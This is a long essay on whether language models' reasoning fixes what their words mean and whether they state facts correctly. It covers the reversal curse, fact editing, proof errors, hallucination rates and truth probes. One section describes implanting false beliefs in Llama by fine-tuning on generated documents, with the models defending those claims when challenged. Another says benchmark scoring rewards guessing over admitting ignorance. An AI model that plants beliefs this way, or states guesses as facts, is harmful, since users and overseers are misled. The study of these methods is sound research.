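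Even a learner who somehow knew that the subject was cats would have to choose which worlds make each sentence true. With three worlds, a sentence could be true in any of $2^3 = 8$ sets of them, so there are $8^3 = 512$ ways to assign sets to the three sentences. Inferential relations exclude most of these. "At least two cats" entails "at least one cat" but not the reverse, "no cats" excludes "at least one cat", and each sentence is true in some world. Only six assignments meet all these conditions. The table lists the numbers of cats that make each sentence true under each assignment, with the ordinary meanings in the top row.

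| "No cats" | "At least one cat" | "At least two cats" |
|---|---|---|
| none | one or two | two |
| none | one or two | one |
| one | none or two | two |
| one | none or two | none |
| two | none or one | one |
| two | none or one | none |

So inference narrows 512 possibilities to six, and knowing which sentences are actually true doesn't single out one of those six either. Suppose a speaker has one cat, and the learner learns that "at least one cat" is true of this speaker and the other two sentences are false. That fits both the top row and the bottom row, but on the bottom row, "at least one cat" would be true of someone with no cats and false of someone with two. Pruss makes the same point in general by keeping the actual world fixed and swapping only the other possible worlds. A model could therefore be right about everything in an atlas without this determining which situations would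 have made its sentences false.

### Newman's objection to pure structure

In the 1920s Bertrand Russell held that science reveals only the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern in which its parts are related. The mathematician Max Newman objected in 1928 that knowing only this structure is knowing almost nothing. Suppose someone learns only that there are three things and a relation that links the first to the second and the second to the third. A spoon, the Moon and the Prado fit this description, because we can define a relation that links the spoon to the Moon, the Moon to the Prado, and nothing else. Any three objects would fit it in the same way, so the person has learned only that at least three things exist.

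The same objection applies to the idea that a model represents Spain because its internal states have the same arrangement as Spanish cities. If any relation is allowed, the states also have the same arrangement as any other collection of that size, such as a set of spoons.

Some philosophers have tried to limit the force of Newman's objection. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of Russell. On the first, scientists know only that some relations or other fit the pattern, which amounts to knowing how many things there are. On the second, they know the structure of the relations that actually hold among the objects, without knowing which objects these are, and this knowledge is far from trivial. Votsis, in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, also argues that Newman never showed that structural knowledge is uninformative.

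Claims about how many things a word applies to can exclude some interpretations. In *Putnam's Paradox*, Bas van Fraassen describes a language whose only non-logical word is "water", and a theory in it which states, for every number N, that at least N things are water and at least N things are not. If water consists of finitely many molecules, this theory is false on any interpretation where "water" denotes water. But such claims do little to exclude interpretations in the cat owners example, because there are enough dogs in the world to take the place of its few cats.

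### What could exclude the other interpretations

The philosopher David Lewis thought that the world helps determine what words refer to. Some properties, which he called natural, mark real similarities between things. Being a cat is natural, whereas being a cat in some worlds and a cherry in others is not. On his view, words refer to the most natural properties that fit the way people use them. Putnam objected that "words refer to natural properties" is one more sentence, which he could reinterpret like the rest. Lewis answered that if words do refer to natural properties, they do so whether or not anyone's theory says so.

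Lewis's proposal deals well with the cherries and also counts against the two rows of the table in which "at least one cat" is true of people with none or two. But "exactly one" and "at most one" seem no less natural than "at least one", and dogs are as natural a kind as cats. The proposal also fits "cat" better than "capital", because being a capital depends on law and custom.

Another reply is that real languages and the real world are much less symmetrical than the example. English speakers also say that cats purr, climb trees and dislike baths. If "cat" meant dogs and every other word kept its meaning, many accepted sentences would become false. But Putnam's method reinterprets all the words together, so a larger vocabulary does not stop it. It only makes the alternative interpretations more contrived, which counts against them if something like Lewis's preference for natural properties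 already applies.

Distances between cities show how the two ideas work together. Valencia is about 300 kilometres in a straight line from both Madrid and Barcelona, which are about 505 kilometres apart. Someone with a map of Spain and a table of these distances that labels the cities X, Y and Z can tell which letter stands for Valencia, but not which of the others stands for Madrid. Adding Seville to the table settles this, because Seville is about 390 kilometres from Madrid and 830 from Barcelona. Only one way of matching the four letters to the map then works, and nobody has had to point at a city. But this person knew that the numbers were distances and that the map was of the right country. If the numbers could stand for any relation among any objects, Newman's objection would apply again, because any four objects would fit equally well.

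Perception and action could settle what structure leaves open. A child who says "cat" when a cat walks in, and then puts out some fish for it, would be wrong every time if "cat" meant dogs. Putnam can reinterpret the sentence "I saw a cat", but not the event of the cat walking in. A few such connections can rule out many interpretations. If people say "at least one cat" exactly when they have one or two cats in front of them, that rules out four of the six rows, and a similar connection for "at least two cats" leaves only the ordinary meanings. The third sentence needs no connection of its own, because inference has already settled its meaning.

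The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a worry about counting a word's connections to things in the world as part of its role. If they count, the chemical make-up of water is part of what "water" means, and people who know no chemistry don't fully know what they are saying when they use the word. This worry is serious for a theory of understanding but matters less for truth conditions, which can depend on facts the speaker doesn't know. The more pressing problem is that a model trained only on text has no such connections of its own.

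A text-only model may have connections to the world indirectly, through the history of its words. Externalists explain reference by such a history, and two-factor theories can do the same. The internally identical networks trained on cat owners' and dog owners' texts could then output sentences with different truth conditions. This is probably the best reply for text-only models, but it requires giving up the claim that inference determines truth conditions. Inference still plays a large role, because where past writers connected only some sentences to the world, the relations among sentences can extend those connections to others, as they did for "no cats".

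Deflationism about truth conditions relies on history too. People who used "cat" for dogs would also accept "'The cat is asleep' is true if and only if the cat is asleep", and as they use the words, they would be right. To apply this sentence to a model, English speakers must first decide whether to translate the model's "cat" as their "cat". That translation is reasonable because the model learned the word from English speakers' writing, but this justification depends on the word's history.

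### Colours and other matching structures

In practice, structure might still narrow the options a great deal. Piantadosi and Hill cite a text-trained model that recovered the layout of colour space, which suggests that a network can learn which colours resemble each other without seeing any. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, Anders Søgaard argued more broadly in 2022 that models represent meanings, because their vectors form nearly the same structure across languages, and nearly the same structure as perceptual and physical spaces. If that is right, one could in principle line up the vectors for two languages without a dictionary, as one can match an unlabelled table of distances to a map.

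Colour is a good test because a match can fail in so many ways. Ten colour words can be paired with ten colours in 3,628,800 ways. The space of colours that people see is lopsided. For example, the most vivid yellows are lighter than the most vivid blues. A structure that closely follows this shape therefore fits the colours much better in one way than in any other. If colours formed a perfectly regular wheel, many pairings would fit equally well, because one could rotate or flip the wheel without changing any distances. Such a match is also not trivial in Newman's sense. Researchers can measure how similar colours look to people without consulting any model, so the relation is fixed in advance and the model's vectors might not have matched it.

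Still, a match of this kind is not enough for reference. When researchers compare the vector for "red" with the colour red, they rely on what "red" means in English to pair them. Even if they align two structures without using labels, they have still chosen which structures to compare. The same vectors might match the light that surfaces reflect, the similarity judgements of people with normal vision, and the layout of a paint manufacturer's catalogue, and matching all three would not make them about any one of them. Resemblance also runs in both directions, so if it were enough for reference, colours would refer to the vectors that resemble them, and no one thinks they do.

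Structural match differs from reference most clearly when a model makes a mistake. Suppose a model's vector for "turquoise" lies close to its vector for "brown". In terms of match, the model's structure fits the colours less well. We can call this a mistake about turquoise only if the vector already stands for turquoise, which, according to Coelho Mollo and Millière, requires a causal connection and a training history that gives the vector the function of representing that colour. If a word gets its reference in some such way, a close match is good evidence that the model has learned correct information about what the word refers to.

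## Whether models that infer well also get the facts right

A model may learn correct information about colours and still reason badly with it, or it may reason well from false information. An encyclopedia contains thousands of truths but can't draw inferences from them, and a careful reasoner who trusts a false rumour will draw many false conclusions from it. Researchers have found versions of both problems in language models.

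### Facts learned in one direction

Anyone who has learned that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also answer the question "Who was the first woman in space?" Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that language models often could not reverse a fact in this way. They made up facts about fictitious celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and wrote 30 paraphrases of each, keeping the name and description in the same order. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it a little further) on these sentences and asked about the facts in both directions.

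| Order in training | Correct, same order | Correct, reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When a question reversed the order of a claim learned in training, the model gave the right name no higher a probability than a random name from the same set. Yet a model such as GPT-4 could easily reverse a sentence in its prompt. The models could therefore draw the inference from a claim in the prompt but not from one they had learned in training.

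GPT-4 had a similar problem with real people. Berglund and colleagues asked it for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it identified 79 percent of them. When they gave it the parents it had named and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33 percent of the time. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son. GPT-4's developers may have trained it to withhold personal information, which would lower its score, but older Llama models without such training also did much better at naming parents than children.

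Later studies suggest that the cause is word order, not a failure to understand inverse relations. In controlled experiments, *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found that models did almost equally well in both directions once their training included both orders. Training a model to fill in hidden parts of a sentence also lets it answer reversed questions, according to *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026), but its internal states for a fact and its reversal stay far apart. The model seems to store the fact twice, once for each direction.

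Newer models do much better, though reversed questions remain harder. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it after reading the part of the article that leads up to it, and as known if the model could also answer four separate questions about it, two in the article's order and two reversed. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but failed to recall 25 to 33 percent when they had to answer immediately. The definitions explain part of this gap, since a model had to pass only one of two tests to count as encoding a fact but had to answer all four questions to count as knowing it.

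Reasoning before answering recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that models had encoded but could not recall directly, and it helped most with reversed questions and obscure facts. When models could choose from a list of answers, they did no worse on reversed questions than on direct ones. This suggests that reasoning might help by producing candidates for the model to check. For example, a model asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club could list bands from Manchester and recall where each one started, until it reached Oasis. Inferential competence improves factual accuracy here only because the fact was already in the weights.

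### Editing a fact and checking what follows from it

Researchers can also change one of a model's facts and see whether related facts change too. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a test of this with 4,000 edits. For instance, if an edit makes Jack Depp the son of Johnny Depp, the model should also treat him as the brother of Lily-Rose Depp. Other questions checked whether the edit carried over to a person's other names and whether unrelated facts stayed the same.

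Researchers tested three methods of editing facts in a model by altering selected weights, using models with up to 20 billion parameters. To make the test fair, they scored only edits that had succeeded and questions about facts the model could state correctly before the edit. Average accuracy still ranged from 38 to 66 percent. Edits nearly always carried over to other names for the same person. They carried over less reliably to logical consequences, especially for well-known subjects, about whom a model has more facts to update. With one method, ROME, GPT-J got 53.8 percent of these consequences right for random subjects and 5.5 percent for popular ones.

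Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better than editing the weights. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, it scored 29 points higher than ROME. As with reversed facts, the model could infer many consequences of a claim in its prompt, but editing its weights so that it output the claim did not make it output the consequences.

This is weaker evidence about ordinary learning than it may seem, because nobody learns a fact by having someone adjust a few connections in their brain. It is also sometimes unclear what should follow from a false fact. If Rome were in France, its inhabitants might speak French or still speak Italian. Cohen and colleagues settled such questions with fixed rules. Under one rule, siblings have the same mother, although half-siblings may not.

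### Proofs about nothing in particular

When a model gives a wrong answer about the Depp family, it may have reasoned badly or lacked a fact. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tests reasoning with problems that use letters such as A15 and A16, which stand for no particular sentences, so a model cannot answer by remembering something about the world. In one task, models had to prove 300 conclusions, all of which follow from the premises. Each line of a proof states a formula and lists up to five earlier formulas that are supposed to imply it, and a program checks whether they do.

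Even strong models made elementary mistakes. GPT-5.2 inferred A15 from "A16 or A15", which is like concluding that someone is in Madrid because they are in Lisbon or Madrid. Arkoudas and Batzoglou then took one bad step from each logically faulty proof by the nine best models and asked the model that had written it whether the step was valid. Every model rejected all of its own bad steps. Each model's average difficulty rating for these questions was below 2 on a scale from 1 to 5.

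Brandom judges a reasoner by which combinations of claims it treats as mistakes. By that test, these models had the right standards, because they could tell good steps from bad ones, but they did not reliably follow those standards when writing a long proof.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou measure this problem with an "epistemic stability index", which compares what a model asserts in one task with what it accepts in another. A model that names Paris as the capital of France, for instance, should not then deny that Paris is in France. For the proofs, let $f$ be the share that contain a step the model itself rejects. The index is

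$$\text{ESI} = 1 - \frac{\log(1 + 5f)}{\log 6}$$

The score is 1 if no proof contains a step that conflicts with the model's own judgements, and 0 if every proof does. GPT-5.2 had the best score, 0.62, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 had the worst, 0.27. Of GPT-5.2's 300 proofs, 58 (19 percent) contained such a step, compared with 54 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The score uses a logarithm, which makes small amounts of inconsistency count for more. Arkoudas and Batzoglou overlook this when they interpret 0.62 as a nearly 40 percent chance that one of GPT-5.2's proofs conflicts with its own judgements.

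Arkoudas and Batzoglou estimate that fewer than 1 in 100 lines of GPT-5.2's proofs contained a logical mistake. But one mistake is enough to invalidate a proof, and the chance of making one grows with the proof's length. The leading models have changed since then, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes.

The experiment also shows how hard it is to test inference entirely apart from knowledge. Gemini 3.1 inferred that some of the formulas could represent a map-colouring type of problem, in which connected points must have different colours. It then used its knowledge of such problems to build a proof around four points that were all connected to one another, and so could not be coloured with only three colours.

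### Reasoning well from a false fact

The opposite case is a model that reasons competently from something false. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained such models in *Believe It or Not*. For each of 24 false claims, they wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true. They then had a language model generate news articles, textbooks and academic papers from that description, and fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 40,000 of these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

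One false claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Besides asking for the temperature, the test questions asked models to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate how much bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. For most of the false claims, the models' answers to questions like these fit the false claim better than the truth. AlphaEdit, a newer method for editing weights directly, performed poorly on the same tests. So editing fails at least partly because of the methods used, since a model can draw the consequences of a new fact if it learns the fact from varied documents.

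Slocum and colleagues also tested whether the fine-tuned models would drop the false claims when challenged. They told the models that their training had included something false and instructed them to reason from first principles. They also had a second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, point out contradictions over four turns of conversation. The fine-tuned models mostly kept to the false claims, and sometimes responded to Claude with arguments for them. Slocum and colleagues then tested whether longer reasoning would help, using another model, Qwen3-32B, and found no consistent effect up to about 1,200 tokens. In one case, Qwen's reasoning included the common advice of 350°F, but its answer was still 450°F.

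We would expect this if reasoning mainly compares claims with one another. The documents contained the false temperature along with background and explanations that supported it, so checking for consistency turned up a good deal of agreement.

Some false claims were harder to implant, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Under that law, gravity at twice the distance would be an eighth as strong instead of a quarter. A model fine-tuned on this claim used it to solve physics problems, and the claim even affected the model's estimates of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. But when shown a text that stated the law and asked what was wrong with it, the model could identify the law as false. Much of the physics it had already learned conflicts with an inverse cube law, whereas little of what it had learned conflicts with the claim about a hotter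 oven.

Coherence therefore protects the model somewhat against falsehood, but only because most of what it had read about gravity was correct. If the corpus had been consistently wrong about gravity, coherence would protect the inverse cube law in the same way. The experiment does not test this directly, because every model in it had first learned from ordinary text.

Telling a model something false in its prompt has a weaker effect than training it on documents. Slocum and colleagues found that a model given a persuasive prompt applied a false claim to related questions but often gave it up when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to strengthen the effect of prompting by training models on documents together with prompts that stated the relevant false fact. These models held on to the facts in their prompts better than an ordinary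 model did, but they still gave them up under repeated pushback, and more easily than models fine-tuned on documents about a single fact.

### Models that have read only old books and newspapers

Historical text offers a more natural version of the experiment, because a model can learn everything it knows from writers who shared the mistakes of their time. Several groups have trained such models from scratch. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents models trained on Polish from before 1918 and lists others. TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion parameters and learned from 54 billion tokens of English from before 1913. The Ranke-4B models have cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. Talkie, one of the largest, has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1930, including books, newspapers and patents (*Time Machine Experiments*, 2026). Asking a modern model to pretend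 that it is 1930 is a poor substitute, because later knowledge can still get into its answers.

*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests TypewriterLM and similar models on descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. It measures surprise, which is higher when a model gives a description a lower probability. Surprise rises for events around each model's cutoff date and stays higher for later ones. So the models are worse at predicting descriptions of events that nobody had written about by the cutoff, however well they have learned the language. The test can't fully rule out that the training data included some later text.

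These results concern which events a model knows of, not how well it reasons from beliefs that later turned out to be false. That reasoning could also be tested. In the 1920s, biologists came to accept that human cells have 48 chromosomes, and they did not correct the number to 46 until 1956. A model trained only on what they wrote before the correction might infer that a human egg cell, which has half the usual number, has 24. The inference would be reasonable, but the answer would be wrong because an egg cell has 23. As the earlier theorems about truthful speakers imply, text shows what its writers believed, and a text-only model has no independent way to count chromosomes.

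### Why a stranger's birthday cannot be inferred

A model can also state falsehoods when all its training text is true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

Their explanation starts from facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Knowing a million other people's birthdays does not help anyone work out Kalai's. Suppose a corpus contains many statements of people's birthdays, and 20 percent of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses this share to estimate that about 20 percent of further birthday statements from the same sources would concern people whose birthdays the corpus never gave. A model that imitates its sources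 will therefore state birthdays for such people about as often, and each date has only a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

Kalai and colleagues prove a precise version. Let $\text{sr}$ be the share of the $N$ training examples that concern a question answered only once, and let $|\mathcal{E}|$ be the number of wrong answers to each question. With at least 99 percent probability, the model's error rate satisfies

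$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \frac{35 + 6 \ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

With 100 million birthday examples, a share of 20 percent, and 364 wrong dates per person, the two middle terms add up to about 0.02. The model's error rate must then be at least $0.18 - \delta$.

The last term, $\delta$, measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of its training text, and ordinary training to predict text tends to make it small. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but its $\delta$ would be large because it would be a bad imitation of people who state birthdays. The result therefore shows that a model trained only to imitate text will make false statements, and that a model can avoid them only by departing from imitation.

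The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, so real models may do worse. It also assumes that the answers to different questions are independent, which is roughly true of birthdays but not of most geography. Someone guessing a country's capital could do better than chance by naming its largest city. Models seldom get widely repeated facts wrong, such as Einstein's birthday.

This analysis counts false answers as errors. An earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, did not need the notion of truth. According to *Innovation* (2026), that version counted a statement as a fact if it could appear in the documents the corpus came from. A mistake shared by all those documents would therefore count as a fact.

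Post-training could teach models to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday therefore earns 1/365 of a point on average, more than "I don't know" would, so training models to do well on such tests teaches them to guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

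They propose telling models that a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right can then expect to score

$$p - (1 - p)\,\frac{t}{1 - t}$$

The expected score from answering is above zero only if $p$, the chance of being right, is greater than the confidence threshold $t$. With $t = 0.9$ the penalty is 9 points, so a random guess at a birthday loses almost 9 points on average, and a model does better by saying that it doesn't know. This rule rewards a model for inferring how likely it is to be right, which can improve truthfulness even when the model can't determine the fact itself.

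### Current results on short factual questions

Tests with short factual questions now often separate knowing the answer from knowing when not to answer. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs one called AA-Omniscience. Its hallucination rate is the share of the questions a model fails to answer correctly on which it gives a wrong answer instead of declining. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) gives the rates for June 2026:

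| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% |

In this group at least, greater general ability did not go with greater restraint. GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 scored 4 and 9 points higher than GLM-5.2 on the company's general index of ability, but both were more likely to state a falsehood when they did not have the right answer.

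Restraint has improved since then. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent on an updated version of the test in November 2026, the lowest among models that answered at least 45 percent of the questions correctly.

Two models can know the same number of facts but differ in how reliably they avoid falsehood. Suppose each answers 45 of 100 questions correctly. If the first has a hallucination rate of 86 percent, it answers about 47 of the other 55 questions wrongly, so more than half of its answers are false. If the second has a rate of 4.2 percent, it gives only about 2 wrong answers, so about 95 percent of its answers are true and it comes close to reliably avoiding falsehood.

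Models do much better on short factual questions when they can look things up. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), another collection of such questions, reports that models with access to tools scored nearly perfectly, but that even the best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did not do so without them. The models already reasoned well enough to answer questions like these but lacked the information.

### Mathematics, where a proof settles the matter

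In mathematics, inference alone can take a model well beyond what anyone has written. In 2026, AI systems proved major results that had been open, so the answers cannot have been in their training text. Arkoudas and Batzoglou hold that deduction does more than repeat its premises. Fermat's last theorem follows from the axioms of mathematics, but nobody knew it was true until Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s.

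The models that do such work are trained on more than text prediction. Arkoudas and Batzoglou say that the leading reasoning models, including Claude, Gemini, and GPT-5 and its successors, are trained with reinforcement learning and can search for promising solutions while they work on a problem. Mathematics suits reinforcement learning because a computer can often check a final answer, and can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. The reward then depends on whether the answer or proof is correct, not on whether it sounds like a mathematician's writing.

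Kalai and colleagues give a small example of how reasoning can reach a fact. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled out the word, checked each letter and correctly answered "1". R1 could work out the spelling, and the answer follows from it. A proof works the same way on a larger scale, because the axioms and rules are in the training text and the theorem follows from them even if no one has proved it yet.

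A model cannot infer a stranger's birthday from what it has read, because all 366 possible dates are consistent with the rest of its knowledge. Rewarding the model for getting other people's birthdays right could teach it those dates, and could teach it to say "I don't know" about everyone else, but any date it gave for the stranger would still be a guess.

A proof checker also makes up for much of the unreliability that Arkoudas and Batzoglou found. If a model had only a 1 percent chance of writing a valid proof on each independent attempt, 500 attempts would include at least one valid proof more than 99 percent of the time. The checker could pick it out by comparing each step with the rules of logic. A model could also list all 366 possible birthdays, but someone would have to consult a birth record to pick out the right one.

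A checked proof establishes that a formal statement follows from certain axioms. People still have to make sure that the statement expresses the theorem they had in mind. But proving the theorem requires no evidence about particular things in the world, such as a birth record, which may be why Brandom found it plausible that relations among sentences could be enough for some mathematical concepts.

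Many everyday facts fall between theorems, which can be derived by reasoning alone, and birthdays, which have to be learned. For example, a model can't work out someone's date of birth, but once it has read that the date was 1 March 2000, it can work out that it was a Wednesday. Calderon and colleagues looked for facts that a model did not seem to have encoded but could answer correctly after reasoning, perhaps by combining other facts or making an educated guess. They found relatively few, and warn that relying on such inferences may lead models to state more falsehoods.

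## Whether models represent truth internally

A model can output an educated guess in the same words as a fact that appeared often in its training text. Its internal states may still differ in the two cases, and researchers have looked for a more general difference between the states that true and false sentences produce. Ravfogel and colleagues explain that learning to predict text might create such a difference because true statements tend to occur near other true statements. When they trained a one-layer network on text of this kind, it memorized individual facts within a few steps and only later began to separate true statements from false ones.

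### Fitting a direction to true and false sentences

To build a truth probe, researchers run labelled sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" through a model and record its activations, the numbers it computes along the way. They usually record one layer at the final token, because only that position has received information from the whole sentence. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this gives a vector $h$ of 4,096 numbers for each sentence. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, then fit a vector of weights $w$ so that

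$$p(\text{true} \mid h) = \sigma\left(w \cdot (h - \mu)\right)$$

is high for true sentences and low for false ones. Here $\mu$ is the average activation vector and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The vector $w$ is called a truth direction. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark introduced a simpler method in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), which takes the average vector for true sentences and subtracts the average for false ones.

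The probe must then classify sentences on new topics, since a probe fitted only to sentences about cities may have learned something about geography rather than truth. A common score, AUROC, is the chance that a random true sentence gets a higher value than a random false one. It is 1 for a perfect probe, 0.5 for guessing, and 0 if every false sentence gets a higher value than every true one. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes could score well on a model that had learned nothing. Their probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on a Llama model with random weights, and all scored 1.0 on the trained model.

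Early probes did well on new topics but failed on negated sentences. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt a method by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, and their probes correctly classified 69 to 97 percent of sentences on unseen topics. Accuracy was 81 to 83 percent on scientific facts but fell to between 37 and 41 percent, worse than guessing, on negations like "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the original facts and some negated sentences about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negations only to between 53 and 60 percent.

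Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler explained this failure in 2024 by distinguishing two directions. One, $g$, separates true from false in every sentence. The other, $a$, does so in affirmative sentences but points the opposite way in negated ones. Let $t$ be 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let $s$ be 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. In simplified form, the part of the activations that depends on truth is

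$$t\,(g + s\,a)$$

Subtracting averages for affirmative sentences gives a probe that points along $g + a$. Among negated sentences, true and false ones differ by $2(g - a)$, so the gap between their scores is

$$(g + a) \cdot 2(g - a) = 2\left(|g|^2 - |a|^2\right)$$

If $a$ is longer than $g$, the gap is negative and the probe gets negated sentences backwards. Training on both affirmative and negated sentences makes it possible to isolate $g$.

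Marks and Tegmark's results show that the same remedy works with opposites. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that their probe for a 13-billion-parameter model, when trained only on sentences like "Sixty is larger than fifty", classified 7 percent of "smaller than" sentences correctly. After training on both, it got 97 percent right on a different subject, Spanish–English translations. A classifier given only the wording of the sentences, not the activations, got 49 percent.

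Poulis and colleagues have since found that the balance between the two directions depends on the layer. At layer 7 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the polarity-dependent direction accounted for about 38 percent of the variation related to truth and the general one for about 10 percent. In these early layers, a probe trained on affirmative sentences about cities scored close to 0 on their negations. The two directions accounted for equal shares at layer 12, the layer Bürger's team had studied. In later layers the general direction dominated, and the probe also worked on negations. The choice of layer can't fully explain why probes fail on negations, because Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed in the last layers of an older model.

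### Using the logic of negation instead of labels

A probe that needs labels can learn only from questions that people can already answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, answers each question both ways. "Are cats mammals?" gives one text with the answer "Yes", $x^+$, and another with the answer "No", $x^-$. Exactly one of the two is right, so a probe for truth should give them probabilities that sum to one. The consistency loss penalizes any departure from this:

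$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[p(x^+) - \left(1 - p(x^-)\right)\right]^2$$

A probe that gave everything a probability of 0.5 would have no consistency loss, so a second term penalizes indecision:

$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\left\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\right\}^2$$

If a probe assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 to the two answers, the losses are 0.01 and 0.04. Training lowers the average sum of the two losses without using any information about which answers are right.

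Across five models and ten datasets, the resulting probes were right 71.2 percent of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted so that both labels came up equally often, were right 67.2 percent of the time, and probes trained with labels reached 83.7 percent. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the probe's stayed above 82 percent. This looks like knowledge the model had but did not output, although putting correctly answered questions there affected models in much the same way, so the unusual prompt may have caused the drop.

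The two losses cannot single out truth, because any property that belongs to exactly one member of each pair satisfies them. A probe that gives 1 to every sentence without "not" and 0 to every sentence with it has zero loss. Burns and colleagues tried to prevent this by subtracting each group's average activations, but the subtraction failed when Levinstein and Herrmann applied the method to simple sentences and their negations. At the last layer, the probe's output averaged 0.97 for affirmative sentences and 0.04 for negated ones, and accuracy across layers was between 50 and 57 percent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) makes the related point that removing the most noticeable difference between the two groups helps only if the next most noticeable one is knowledge.

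With 10 pairs, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ ways to mark one sentence in each pair. All of them have zero loss, but only one marks the true sentences. Another marks what most people believe, provided most people have a view on each question.

More logical constraints would exclude some of these rivals. Majority belief, for example, can break the rules for "and". Suppose one person accepts both p and q, another accepts only p, and a third accepts only q. Most of them accept p and most accept q, but only one accepts "p and q". But a complete and consistent story in which Barcelona is the capital of Spain satisfies every rule of logic, and so does any possible world. Therefore, no set of logical constraints can separate what is true from what is true in such a story.

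### Four standards for calling a state a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for treating an internal state as a belief, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the state should mostly match the facts on subjects where the model ought to know them.
- Coherence: it should respect logic, and should not change when someone rephrases "The cup is to the right of the dog" as "The dog is to the left of the cup".
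- Uniformity: one method of reading it should work for cities, numbers and everything else.
- Use: the model's output should depend on it in the way that action depends on belief.

Their earlier paper gives an example of accuracy without use. An investor whose uncle is always wrong about share prices can forecast them well by reversing the uncle's tips. The forecasts rely entirely on the uncle, but he doesn't believe them, since he buys shares according to his own tips. Similarly, a probe can extract correct answers from a model that doesn't itself treat them as correct.

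Recent probes easily meet the accuracy standard on simple statements. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on statements whose truth depended on definitions, empirical facts, logic, a work of fiction, or ethics. They used a separate probe for each kind of statement, and each scored above 0.95 on its own kind.

Probe results are more coherent in stronger models. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative sentences about six topics and tested them on negations. The probes beat chance on no topics for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-3.1-8B, and all six for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B. Beating chance is a weak test, but four kinds of probe gave similar results on the stronger models, so the earlier failures were probably due largely to the models rather than the probes. Probes trained on single statements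 also worked on sentences with "and" and "or", though less well with "or" on half the topics.

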